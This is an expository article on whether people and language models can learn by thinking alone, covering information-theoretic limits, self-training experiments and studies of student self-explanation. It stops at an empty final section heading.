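# Learning by thinking in people and in models trained on their own outputs

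## What it means to learn without new observations

Learning by thinking is gaining knowledge or ability through mental processes alone, without new observations. Suppose three gears sit in a row with their teeth interlocking, and the left one turns clockwise. To work out which way the right one turns, most people picture the left gear moving and see how the others respond. The middle gear turns anticlockwise, so the right one turns clockwise. They could not have given that answer a moment earlier, and they reached it without looking at anything or asking anyone. Some people who go on to longer rows find a rule that lets them answer without picturing the gears.

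In a 1964 essay on thought experiments, which scientists carry out only in imagination, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn asked how someone "relying exclusively upon familiar data" can arrive at new knowledge of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) raises the further question of where new information comes from, if learning about the world requires it.

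AI developers now have a practical interest in whether learning is possible without new observations. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *When Updating Stops Being Learning* that good text is growing scarce and costly. Researchers have therefore turned to training models on text the models wrote themselves. The argument is that if people can learn by thinking, perhaps models can too.

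### Knowledge in a form the learner cannot use

The term "learning by thinking" is Tania Lombrozo's. Her book chapter *Learning by Thinking in Science and in Everyday Life* (2019) contrasts it with learning from observation and learning from testimony, both of which bring in evidence from outside the head. A child who puzzles over the riddle "What has a single eye but cannot see?" and finally thinks of a needle has learned something without being told the answer.

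Her later review, Lombrozo (2024), *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, describes four varieties. A writer learns through explanation when trying to set out her idea helps her understand it better. The person with the gears learns through simulation. Darwin learned through analogy when he drew new conclusions about change in nature by comparing it with the breeding of domestic animals. People learn through reasoning when they combine two things they already believe into a third. Lombrozo does not offer these as a complete list, and they can overlap, since an explanation may well contain a simulation.

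Any of the four can be corrective or generative. In a corrective case, the learner discovers a flaw in what they already had, as when someone who is sure how a zip works tries to explain it and finds that they cannot. In a generative case, the learner builds something they did not have, such as the answer about the third gear. Both count as learning, even though a corrective episode can end with the learner knowing that the old answer was bad but having no new one.

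According to Lombrozo, people can gain new knowledge from old material because they already have the content, but in a form they cannot use. Suppose a driver knows that today is Wednesday and that she should avoid a particular campus car park on Wednesdays. These facts imply that she should park elsewhere today, but she may still drive straight there because she has not put them together. Once she does, she can head for another car park, allow ten minutes for the walk back, and warn a colleague.

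Numerals show the same thing with no inference involved. LXXXVIII and 88 represent the same number, but a reader can tell that it is even from the last digit of 88 and not from the last symbol of LXXXVIII. The usual method of adding in columns also works with Arabic numerals but not Roman ones. Lombrozo says that the two representations differ in their accessibility conditions, meaning which mental processes can take them as input. She uses the term representational extraction for turning knowledge held in one form into another that other mental processes can use.

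The gears example needs a little more explanation than the car park, because nobody who pictures the gears starts from stated premises. The physicist Ernst Mach thought that such cases draw on "instinctive knowledge", which people build up from past experience without putting it into words. Lombrozo's chapter takes a similar view. A philosopher can always rewrite an episode of learning by thinking afterwards as an argument with premises and a conclusion. But the thinker often could not have reached the conclusion by arguing, because they did not have the premises as sentences. They had them as memories of how things move, or as a habit of preferring some explanations to others. The conclusion feels new because the thinker did not use these premises until they simulated or explained something.

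A valid deduction from true premises guarantees a true conclusion. The other processes of learning by thinking are reliable only to the extent that evolution, experience or, in a machine, deliberate design has fitted them to the world, and Lombrozo claims only that they are somewhat reliable.

Lombrozo also asks why a learner should need to think at all. An ideal learner would work out every consequence of a fact as soon as it learned the fact. Real learners have limited time and memory, each fact has endless consequences, and nobody knows in advance which will matter, so it makes sense to work them out as needed. Lombrozo therefore expects learning by thinking to play different roles in people and machines as machines escape human limits.

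Her account removes the paradox, but it requires the content to be in the learner already. A driver who has never read the sign cannot work out by thinking alone which car park to avoid on Wednesdays.

### How a language model learns, and what stays learned

A language model is a large network of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and training adjusts these weights whenever the model makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Most of the adjusting happens in pretraining, when the model works through a vast body of text and predicts each next word. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights in the same way on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, a rule scores them, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. According to the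 Safety Report, recent gains in ability have come increasingly from this later training and from extra computing while a model is in use, more than from making models larger.

Training a model on its own outputs means updating its weights on text that it or an earlier version of it generated. Wang and colleagues describe the usual cycle, in which the model writes questions, selects some of them, writes answers, and scores the answers. Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on the results then produces a new version, which begins the next round.

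An outside signal is any information that comes from outside the learner, such as an answer key, a program that runs code, a teacher's prompt or a new document. A closed loop is a process that repeatedly trains a model on its own outputs with no outside signal. Many methods that people call self-improvement are not closed loops. STaR, for example, has a model write out its reasoning on many problems and then fine-tunes the model on the reasoning that reached the correct answer, so someone must supply the correct answers.

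Lombrozo's example of a machine learning by thinking involves no training. She reports asking OpenAI's GPT-4 whether 420 is 60% of 700. It answered no, wrote out that 0.60 × 700 = 420, and reversed its answer, with no feedback from her. A language model chooses each word based on all the text so far, including its own, so writing out the arithmetic made the right answer far more probable.

This is an in-context gain, meaning a better answer that comes from reasoning before answering and leaves the weights unchanged. A new conversation starts from the same weights, so GPT-4 could make the same slip again. A lasting gain is still present later without repeating the thinking, held in memory for a person and in the weights for a model. Han, Zhang and Yang (2026) observe in *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* that better performance through thinking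 does not always amount to durable learning in a model's weights. Among the methods they survey, prompting a model to reason step by step gives an in-context gain, while Self-Instruct gives a lasting one. In Self-Instruct, a model expanded 175 starting tasks, a small outside signal, into about 52,000 instructions, and fine-tuning on them raised its score on a test of following written instructions by 33 percentage points.

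Someone who works out the gears problem will often remember the answer, because thinking about it also leaves a memory. In a model, reasoning and storing the result are separate operations, and a developer has to decide to run the second and choose what to store. The GPT-4 exchange therefore supports the claim that models can reach better answers by reasoning, but the claim that they can improve by training on that reasoning needs separate evidence.

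### The limit that information theory sets

A theorem about mutual information seems to rule out learning without new observations. Mutual information, a quantity from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of your sight. A witness who always reports the result truthfully gives you one bit of information about it, and a witness who answers at random gives you none. If the witness tells a friend and the friend tells you, the friend may garble the report but cannot add information about the toss.

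The data-processing inequality generalises the case of the friend: processing data cannot increase the information it carries about something else. For a language model, let X be some fact about the world, P the model's weights and Q the text that the model generates. The three form a chain, X → P → Q, in which the world shapes the text only by way of the weights. Then

I(X;Q) ≤ I(X;P)

where I stands for mutual information. The proof is short. The information that P and Q together carry about X splits in two ways:

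I(X;P,Q) = I(X;P) + I(X;Q|P) = I(X;Q) + I(X;P|Q)

The term I(X;Q|P) is the information about X that the text adds to what the weights already contain. It is zero because the model generates the text from the weights and random choices that are independent of X. Since I(X;P|Q) cannot be negative, I(X;Q) ≤ I(X;P).

Wang and colleagues extend the argument to the newly trained model. Its weights, P′, depend only on the old weights, the generated text and more random choices. By the same reasoning, I(X;P′) ≤ I(X;P), so the new model carries no more information about the world than the old one. This holds for any method of generating text, any method of training on it, and any number of rounds.

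This argument assumes that no outside signal enters. A new document, an answer key or a running program adds a second path from the world to the new weights, so the chain no longer describes the process. According to *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026), outside signals include fresh human data, feedback from an environment, and any verifier that is fixed and independent of the model's current state. A model that grades its own work therefore stays inside the closed loop, however strictly it grades.

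Taken at face value, the inequality would also make it impossible for people to learn by thinking. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that mathematicians derive new results from axioms without external information, and that by this measure their derivations should be worthless. The measure misses something, but researchers still disagree about how promising closed loops are. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) is among the more pessimistic works.

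### Usable information

Shannon's measure of information assumes a learner with unlimited computing power, so a theorem counts as known as soon as the axioms are. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) instead defines usable information as the information that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data.

Their definition starts from a set V of predictors, which are the ways of guessing open to the learner. Let D be the data and X the fact to be guessed. For each predictor, take the average of −log₂ of the probability that it gives to the true answer. This penalty is zero for certainty in the right answer and one bit for an even bet between two. Write Hᵥ(X|D) for the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V achieves with the data in hand, and Hᵥ(X) for the lowest without it. Then

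Iᵥ(D→X) = Hᵥ(X) − Hᵥ(X|D)

Usable information is how much the data improves the learner's best guess. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. If V is smaller, processing the data can increase its usable information. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with an intercepted encrypted message. With the public key and unlimited computing power, the encrypted text carries exactly as much information as the plain text, but it is nearly useless to a human reader until someone deciphers it.

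Suppose each card in a pile shows the product of two different two-digit primes, and a learner must say whether the smaller prime ends in 9. The answer is yes for half the cards, and the look of the digits gives no hint. A learner who can only glance at a card, such as one that reads 8,633, can do no better than guess. The learner's uncertainty about the answer is one bit with or without the card, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

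The learner now divides 8,633 by each two-digit prime in turn, starting from 11. The twentieth, 89, divides it exactly, and the learner writes "89 × 97" on the card. A glance at the card now shows that the answer is yes, so the penalty falls to zero and the usable information rises to 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The Shannon information is still one bit, as it was from the start, because a number has only one set of prime factors, so 8,633 already determined the answer.

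Xu and colleagues describe their measure as violating the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains more precisely that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable, so the theorem still holds. The measure quantifies representational extraction.

For a model, the long division is an in-context gain. If a developer then trains the model on thousands of such worked examples, it may be able to give some of the answers without writing out the steps, and the gain is then a lasting one, stored in the weights. No theorem rules this out. However, the gain depends on the divisions being right, which is easy to check in arithmetic because anyone can multiply 89 by 97.

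The definition also limits what thinking can do. If the data has no bearing on the fact, usable information is zero whatever the learner does to the data. As long as the learner knows how common each answer is overall, usable information can never exceed Shannon information. If a model's training text contains nothing about a new compound's melting point, and nothing from which it could be worked out, the model cannot learn the melting point by writing about the compound, however much it writes.

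A striking machine example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess with only the rules and practice against itself, and no human games to learn from. Finzi and colleagues use it to show how much a description of a procedure differs from the result of running it, when running it takes thousands of hours on specialised chips. The rules determine every truth about chess, but no learner with limited computing power can work out all those truths from the rules. The rules also determined who won each practice game, so AlphaZero had a perfectly reliable and readily available outside signal. Most subjects that people write about have nothing like it.

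Not every kind of processing helps. Finzi and colleagues compared three cellular automata, which are rows of two-state cells. At each step, a fixed rule sets every cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. They started from random rows of 64 cells, applied each rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The three programs were nearly identical and used the same amount of computation. The models learned rule 15 quickly because there was little in its pattern to learn. They made no progress on rule 30 because its output was noise to any learner of their size. Rule 54 was the only one on which they kept improving as training continued, storing more and more structure in their weights.

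## Testing whether a learner gained knowledge by thinking alone

To credit a gain to thinking, a researcher has to rule out every other possible cause. A student who explains a chapter to herself may do better on the exam because she explained it, because she spent an extra hour on the chapter, or because she checked her explanation against the answers in the back of the book. A model trained on its own reasoning may do better because of the reasoning, or because someone removed all the reasoning that reached wrong answers. Researchers can use the same five questions to tell these causes apart in people and in models.

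1. What did the learner receive? Everything that reached it during the episode counts, including hints in the wording of a question.
2. What did the learner generate? It might be an explanation, an imagined scene, a comparison, or a set of practice questions with answers.
3. What was the checker? The checker is whatever decides which of these thoughts to keep. It can be logic, memory, a vote among several answers, the learner's own judgement or an outside signal.
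4. Did the gain last? The learner should still do better later, without repeating the thinking.
5. Did the gain transfer? Transfer is success on problems that differ from those studied.

Someone who works out the three-gear problem is given a description of the gears and the direction of the first one. They picture the gears turning and check the picture against their memory of how solid objects push each other. So far this is learning by thinking, but the last two questions still need a test. A researcher could come back a week later, ask for an immediate answer, and then ask about three gears that each touch the other two. Those gears jam, because touching gears must turn in opposite directions. GPT-4 also received only a question when it corrected itself about 420 and 700, but its gain ended with the conversation.

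### Controls for people

Research on self-explanation began when, according to Lombrozo, researchers noticed that good students spent more time than poor students explaining texts and examples to themselves. This could not show that explaining helps, since good students may just do more of it. Later experimenters therefore prompted some students to explain and compared them with students who were not prompted.

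Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether explaining teaches people about gears. She randomly assigns volunteers to two groups and gives everyone the same page of worked examples and the same twenty minutes. One group explains each example aloud. The other does an active control task, such as rereading the page or copying its diagrams, because people who sat idle might do worse merely from paying less attention to the page. Nobody in either group finds out whether their explanations or answers are right. Even a nod from the psychologist at a good explanation would be an outside signal.

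She then waits a week before testing, because people tested the same afternoon could also do well by using what they still had in mind. Explaining may make people curious enough to look gears up during that week, so she should ask whether they did. Her test includes problems that the page did not cover, such as the three gears that jam, where memorising the page should help little. Lombrozo reports that prompting students to explain helped most, relative to control groups, on problems that went beyond the material studied.

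Analogy is harder to isolate because in most experiments on it, the researcher supplies the analogy and then measures whether people can use it. Lombrozo cautions that what people learn in these studies reflects the researcher's choice of analogy as well as their own thinking. Darwin had to notice his analogy with breeding himself, but a volunteer who reads a page about breeding just before a question on natural selection does not. If the volunteer knows a thousand stories, any of which might have been the useful one, giving them the right one supplies about log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits of information.

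Some studies come close to isolating the thinking by giving every participant the same analogy or examples and prompting only some to use the analogy or compare the examples. Both groups have the same material, so any difference comes from what the prompt made people do with it. But the prompt also reveals that the material is relevant, which the other group has to discover. A pure test would leave people to find an analogy in their own memory. Lombrozo notes that most demonstrations of analogy in AI have the same weakness, because the person running the test writes the analogy into the question.

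### Controls for models

A model trained by "self-improvement" may still have learned from outside sources. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) define self-improvement as a process that runs without continuous human supervision, and they explicitly allow it to include teacher models, verifiers and reward models (models that score answers). A researcher who wants to know how much came from the model's own thinking has to list every outside signal in the training recipe.

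Answer keys are the easiest source of outside information to spot, as when STaR uses them to filter rationales (written reasoning steps). Seed questions are also a source, since whoever writes them decides what is worth practising and often mentions useful facts. Running code returns results that the model did not write. Text from a stronger model contains some of what that model learned from its own training data.

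The choice of when to stop is easier to overlook. Models trained on their own outputs often improve for a few rounds and then get worse, so a developer must choose which version to keep. If the developer scores 15 versions on a labelled test and keeps the best, the choice supplies at most log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9 bits about the labels. That is very little information, but the best score probably overstates that version's accuracy, because the highest of 15 noisy scores is partly due to luck. Wang and colleagues show that a developer can choose without labels, by comparing the text generated in each round with the text from the round before and stopping when little of it is new. Across six methods, this rule raised average accuracy from 39.01% to 46.32%, within 0.83 points of the accuracy from picking the best version on the test itself.

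Two training runs in the same paper can check answers differently. Wang and colleagues show accuracy rising and then falling in a basic loop that compares each answer with the true one, so the answer key is an outside signal. Their own method uses the model's most common answer instead of the key.

The list must also cover pretraining, because a model may already have seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect graders, describes a check for this. Researchers gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, and Meta's Llama3.1-8B reconstructed 3.8%. A rise in the Qwen model's score on MATH-500 may therefore come partly from recall.

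Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, took both kinds of precaution. They used reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers, to train a small Qwen model on mathematics problems, then tested it on 120 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for school pupils. Before training, they removed every training problem that duplicated one from the 2022 or 2023 examinations. They chose the final version of the model using a set of problems separate from the test.

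To find out whether a model has kept the conclusions it reached, a researcher should test it with no reasoning allowed. Training can raise a score because the model stores results and can give them straight away, or because it learns to reason at greater length and works them out afresh each time. The trained model in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues wrote about 6,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, twice as many as the untrained one. If such a model improves only when it can write out its reasoning, it has kept the habit of longer reasoning but not the conclusions. The test should include hard problems, because Lombrozo reports that step-by-step reasoning has its largest advantage over direct answers on complex ones.

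### Counting the bits in an answer key

An answer key that only passes or fails each sample has two possible outcomes, so it can supply at most one bit per sample. It supplies less when the outcome is easy to predict. If the model is right with probability p, the average information in a grade is at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At p = 0.5, each grade is as unpredictable as a fair coin toss, and H(p) is 1 bit. At p = 0.9, a pass is expected and gives only −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits, while a fail gives −log₂ 0.1 ≈ 3.32 bits. H(p), the average, is then 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 0.47 bits.

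For 1,000 samples, the ceiling is therefore 1,000 bits at p = 0.5, about 470 bits at p = 0.9, and about 81 bits at p = 0.99. A computer uses 1,000 bits to store just 125 characters of plain text.

The essay *bits per sample*, on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, compares grading a model's answer with showing it the correct one. A model that gives the right answer 1% of the time gets −log₂ 0.01 ≈ 6.6 bits from seeing it, but an average of only 0.08 bits from a pass or fail grade. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) notes that H(p), the average information in the grade, is an upper limit, and the model may learn less. It also notes that some bits are more useful than others, since whether you succeeded at a task almost always matters to that task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment online rarely does.

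The total for 1,000 samples also applies only if they answer different questions. Grading 1,000 attempts at one question against a key cannot supply more information than the answer contains, which is about 10 bits if the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, all equally likely.

If the model grades its own answers without an answer key, the process is a closed loop. By the data-processing inequality, a thousand such grades add 0 bits of information about the world, whether p is 0.5 or 0.9, and so does a vote among the model's own answers.

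Scores can still rise in such a loop. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* points out that when one family of models supplies the answers, targets and judgements, a higher score may show only that the models agree with each other more. But a model can benefit without new information, since it can still raise the usable information in its text, as with the factorisation of 8,633.

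Imperfect outside graders fall between these two cases. If the model is right half the time and the grader makes a mistake on 10% of samples, each grade supplies at most 1 − H(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits of information. A grader that is wrong half the time supplies none.

### Better elicitation or new ability

*Checking the Checkers* reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on the true answers. Training with random rewards is like giving people an active control task, because the model practises on the same questions with the same amount of computing, but the rewards don't depend on whether its answers are right. On this evidence, about three-quarters of the apparent gain did not depend on the answer key.

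The most likely explanation is elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has. Training can make a model use a way of reasoning more often without teaching it a new one. In other cases the low starting score is misleading. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen's untrained models did much worse when questioned in the official chat format, so their scores before training probably understated their ability. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model getting used to the format. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examines how much of the improvement outside mathematics comes from the way a model presents its answers.

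The prompt can also elicit knowledge a model already has. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. Some strings followed an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, and others stood alone. The results differed sharply, although the rewards were random in both cases. A prompt should therefore count among the outside signals even when it contains no mathematics.

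*Checking the Checkers* reports that random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse, and that the Qwen model's gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME. The review gives three rival explanations for the Qwen model's gains and treats the matter as open. A detail of the training method may strengthen the model's existing tendency to reason in the style of computer code, the model may have already seen the test problems, or stronger models may have more ability for training to bring out.

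A simpler control, which needs no training, is to give the untrained model many attempts at each problem and count the problems it solves at least once. This measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied this control to 29 school-level word problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

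The control somewhat favors the untrained model. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. A user with 64 different answers also cannot know which one is right, so a model that gives the right answer on the first try is a real improvement for that user.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the gain could come from elicitation by controlling the first word the untrained model wrote. Their trained model almost always began with "Alright". When they forced the untrained model to begin with the same word and then write the rest itself, its success rate on the AIME problems rose from 10.00% to 13.23%. The trained model's rate was 19.32%, so one word recovered 35% of the gain. Choosing that word from a vocabulary of 100,000 or more tokens takes about 17 bits of information.

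They then ran the two models side by side. Where the models disagreed on the most likely next token, about 4% of the time, they used the trained model's choice, and the untrained model wrote everything else. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. The untrained model evidently needed help at only a few key points. Simple rules, such as inserting the word "Wait" to make the model reconsider, did not produce the same benefit, so training had taught the model something about which choice to make and when.

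Findings like these explain how training can improve a model so much with so few bits of information. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that training on a single problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score by 17.8 points, and that training on four problems worked as well as training on 1,209. The answer to one problem cannot contain that much mathematics. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, suggests that reinforcement learning succeeds when the model is already only a few bits away from doing the task well. The few bits in the rewards are all about success at the task, while most of the information from pretraining is about other things. By the same reasoning, reinforcement learning could not teach a language from scratch.

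New ability does sometimes appear. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a family of puzzles that a Qwen model never solved in 128 attempts per puzzle. After several stages of reinforcement learning, it solved every one. Grading whole solutions as pass or fail gives no information while every attempt fails, so training needs an earlier stage, for example one that rewards partial success. Longer training can also help. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, a model whose accuracy seemed to have stalled at 30% reached 40.8% after 2,000 more training steps, which the paper describes as a modest improvement in reasoning itself.

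*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these results. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning took a model beyond what it could already do in 128 attempts only when pretraining had covered the task lightly and the practice problems were at the edge of the model's competence. Pretraining covers standard mathematics and coding tests heavily, so a higher score on one of them is weak evidence that a model has learned to do anything new.

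## Having the learner explain material to itself

Textbooks leave out many of the steps a reader needs. In one physics textbook, a block hangs from three strings that meet at a knot, and the worked solution analyzes the knot rather than the block without explaining why. A student who stops to ask why may notice that the three strings pull on the knot and that, since the knot stays still, their pulls must cancel. She would then have filled in the missing step using Newton's laws, which she already knew.

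Psychologists call this self-explanation. It means making inferences that go beyond the material to make sense of it, so paraphrasing does not count. Lombrozo calls it learning through explanation, though here the learner usually has a text to explain.

### Good and poor students

The best-known early evidence comes from *Self-Explanations* (Chi, Bassok and colleagues, 1989), a study of eight students who had not taken physics at university. They spent between 8 and 29 hours learning mechanics in a laboratory. Each had to answer a set of questions about a mechanics chapter correctly before studying three worked examples while talking aloud. They then solved 19 problems without feedback. Twelve closely resembled the examples, and seven were harder problems from the end of the chapter.

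The researchers then split the students into the four best and the four worst problem-solvers, who averaged 82% and 46%. For each example, the good students had made about 16 remarks explaining the physics, and the poor students about four. Both groups said about the same amount while solving problems, so the good students were not simply more talkative. They also did not know more physics to begin with. When asked to state Newton's three laws before seeing the examples, both groups gave on average 5.5 of the 12 components the researchers were looking for.

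About a third of the good students' explanations drew on the laws, as when one student concluded that the forces on the knot had to cancel out, but almost none of the poor students' explanations did. The poor students could recite the laws but did not connect them to the lines they were reading. The researchers suggest that explaining may make parts of the laws accessible that a student had stored but could not easily use, which is very close to Lombrozo's representational extraction. They add that their data cannot distinguish this from the student having missed those parts altogether.

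Nobody assigned the students to explain or not, so the study cannot show that explaining caused the better scores. The good students also spent 13 minutes on each example, while the poor ones spent about seven. With four students in each group, the difference in total remarks (t = 1.97) is significant at the usual 5% level only in a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that poor students might talk more.

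### Asking students to explain

Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994), in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, therefore asked only some students to explain what they read. They recruited 24 eighth-graders (about 13 years old) who had never taken biology and gave them 101 sentences about blood circulation from a school textbook. Fourteen pupils explained each sentence aloud after reading it, while the other ten read the whole text twice.

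In two sentences, the text explains that the septum divides the heart lengthwise into two sides, and that the right side pumps blood to the lungs while the left side pumps it to the rest of the body. It does not explain what the septum is for. One pupil worked out that it must be like a wall, "so that the blood doesn't get mixed up". Her explanation nearly answered a later test question about why a hole in the septum would make oxygen delivery less efficient, which she could not have answered just by rereading the two sentences.

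Pupils who explained the text to themselves improved by 32 percentage points from the first test to the last, compared with 22 points for those who read it twice. On the hardest questions, which required inferences not stated in the text, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points. Pupils with high and low scores on a general achievement test benefited equally from explaining.

It is hard to credit the ten-point difference to explaining alone. The researchers had hoped that reading twice would take as long as explaining, but the explainers studied for an average of 2 hours 5 minutes and the pupils who read twice for 1 hour 6 minutes. At 22 places in the text, the experimenter also asked the explainers what a part of the body was for. The text gave the answer for only half of these parts, so the questions pointed the pupils to gaps they might not have noticed. Both groups could look at the text during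 the test, so the scores do not measure memory alone.

On the other hand, some pupils in the comparison group were probably explaining to themselves anyway. Two of the ten drew about 20 diagrams each, and among the explainers, only those who explained the most drew that many. This would make the measured benefit smaller than the true one.

The researchers also recorded where the explanations came from. Pupils produced 41% of them by combining a sentence with earlier sentences and 30% by combining it with common sense or background knowledge. The rest came from personal memories, analogies and other sources. *The Content of Self-Explanations*, a later analysis of the physics students, finds a similar mixture. Some explanations applied a general principle from the chapter to the line being explained, and others generalised from the example to a principle the student had not fully understood.

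Many of the pupils' explanations were wrong. The four pupils who explained most averaged 87 explanations, 61 of them correct. The four who explained least (leaving out two whose ability scores were missing or unusual) averaged 29, 14 of them correct. Nobody corrected the mistakes, yet all the pupils who explained a lot finished with a correct picture of how blood circulates. They probably discovered some mistakes by reading on, because a wrong guess about the heart eventually conflicts with another sentence in the text.

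### How large the gain is and whether it lasts

Since then, dozens of experiments have compared students who were prompted to explain with students who were not. Bisra, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Inducing Self-Explanation*, pooled 69 results from 64 research reports and found an average effect size of g = 0.55. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who was prompted to explain did better than about 71% of those who were not.

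The size of the effect depends on what the comparison group did. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a summary for teachers from the Technical University of Munich, reports an average effect of 0.67 when that group received no additional explanation, 0.35 when it received a ready-made explanation, and 0.30 when it used another study technique. Roughly half of the benefit therefore seems to come from having any explanation or from working actively on the material.

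Students who explain a lesson to themselves might benefit from the content the explanation adds rather than from producing it. If so, giving them the explanation would work just as well. LearnLab's *Hausmann Study* tested this, and its preliminary results favoured students who produced their own explanations. However, Rittle-Johnson, Loehr and Durkin (2017), in *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, report that mathematics students given good explanations learned about as much as those who wrote their own, usually in less time.

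Their review notes that many young children think an equals sign means "add everything up", so they fill the gap in 5 + 3 + 7 = 5 + __ with 15 or 20. Prompting them to explain why 10 is right helps them solve such problems. But the prompts added nothing when researchers first taught the children what an equals sign means. Without that teaching, the prompts seem to have helped children work out the meaning for themselves.

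Rittle-Johnson and her colleagues also pooled 26 published experiments on mathematics and separated tests taken on the same day from tests taken between a week and a month later:

| What the test measured | Same day | After a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Using a procedure the student had practised | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Understanding the concepts | 0.33 | −0.05 |
| Adapting a procedure to new kinds of problem | 0.46 | 0.32 |

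Only the last of the delayed effects is statistically significant. Each estimate comes from six or seven experiments, so a modest lasting benefit to the other two remains possible. The evidence from ordinary lessons is also limited. Only seven of the experiments took place in classrooms, four of them with computer tutoring systems, and even the same-day gain in practised procedures (0.38) fell just short of significance.

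These numbers are stronger evidence of transfer than of lasting gains, which gives some support to the idea that explaining does more than help students memorise. The wider set of studies is less clear. Bisra and colleagues found nearly the same effect on tests of transfer (0.53) as on tests of recall (0.50).

Longer study time doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. In the mathematics experiments, the benefit was not significantly smaller when both groups studied for the same time. In the larger collection, the effect was 0.72 when explainers took longer and 0.41 when times were equal. However, only five studies had equal times, and 47 of the 69 did not report the difference in time.

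### What explaining changes

Trying to explain something may make people look for patterns that cover many cases, because a good explanation usually covers more than one. Joseph Williams and Tania Lombrozo tested this in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization* (2010). Participants studied pictures of two types of imaginary robots. Body shape, an obvious feature, predicted the type of three-quarters of the robots, while foot shape, which was less obvious, predicted the type of all of them. People who explained why each robot belonged to its type were more likely to discover the rule about feet than people who described the robots, thought aloud or studied as they liked. The people who described the robots remembered individual details better than those who explained.

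The experiment shows that explaining can both help and hinder learning. People who explain a case look past its details to what it shares with other cases. This helps them find a broad pattern if there is one, but it can lead them to overgeneralise when the pattern has exceptions.

Trying to explain something can also show learners that they understand it less well than they thought. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. After writing step-by-step explanations of how some of these devices work, the participants rated their understanding lower. The drop was much smaller for facts such as the capitals of countries, and people were fairly accurate about whether they could retell the plot of a film. Rozenblit and Keil call this overconfidence about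 how things work the illusion of explanatory depth. People can picture a toilet flushing and name its parts, and they mistake this for knowing how one event causes the next.

The participants found out for themselves that their explanations were poor when they tried to write the next step and had nothing to write. This is a corrective case in Lombrozo's sense, and it helps with studying because a student who knows where the gap is can go back and fill it. In the 1989 study, only the good physics students judged accurately which lines they had understood.

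According to *Learning from examples via self-explanations* (2018), the benefit of explaining material to oneself depends on how accurate and complete the explanations are. This is hard to test because students who would have learned well anyway may also write better explanations. *Worked examples, cognitive aptitudes and the self-explanation mechanism* (Bichler, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examined the question with data from 115 university students who worked on six statistics problems. Half received worked solutions, half only the problems, and everyone had to justify their answers in writing. The researchers scored the justifications and asked whether the worked solutions helped because they led students to write better justifications.

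Better justifications accounted for an estimated 0.43 points on a 26-point test for students with average prior knowledge, 0.63 points for those who knew less, and 0.25 points for those who knew more, though the last estimate could easily be zero. Students with little working memory also benefited from better justifications, but those with a lot did not. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, with 74 students and three problems, found no such effect.

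Even the positive result is small. The justifications were poor, averaging about 16 points out of 54 with worked solutions and 14 without. The researchers also acknowledge that 115 students are too few for the analysis to be reliable. The experiment randomly assigned the worked solutions, not the quality of the explanations, so the link between better explanations and better scores is only a correlation. The experiment is mainly useful for suggesting that students who already know the subject, or who can hold a lot in mind, gain less from explaining it to themselves.

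### Programs that learn from explanations

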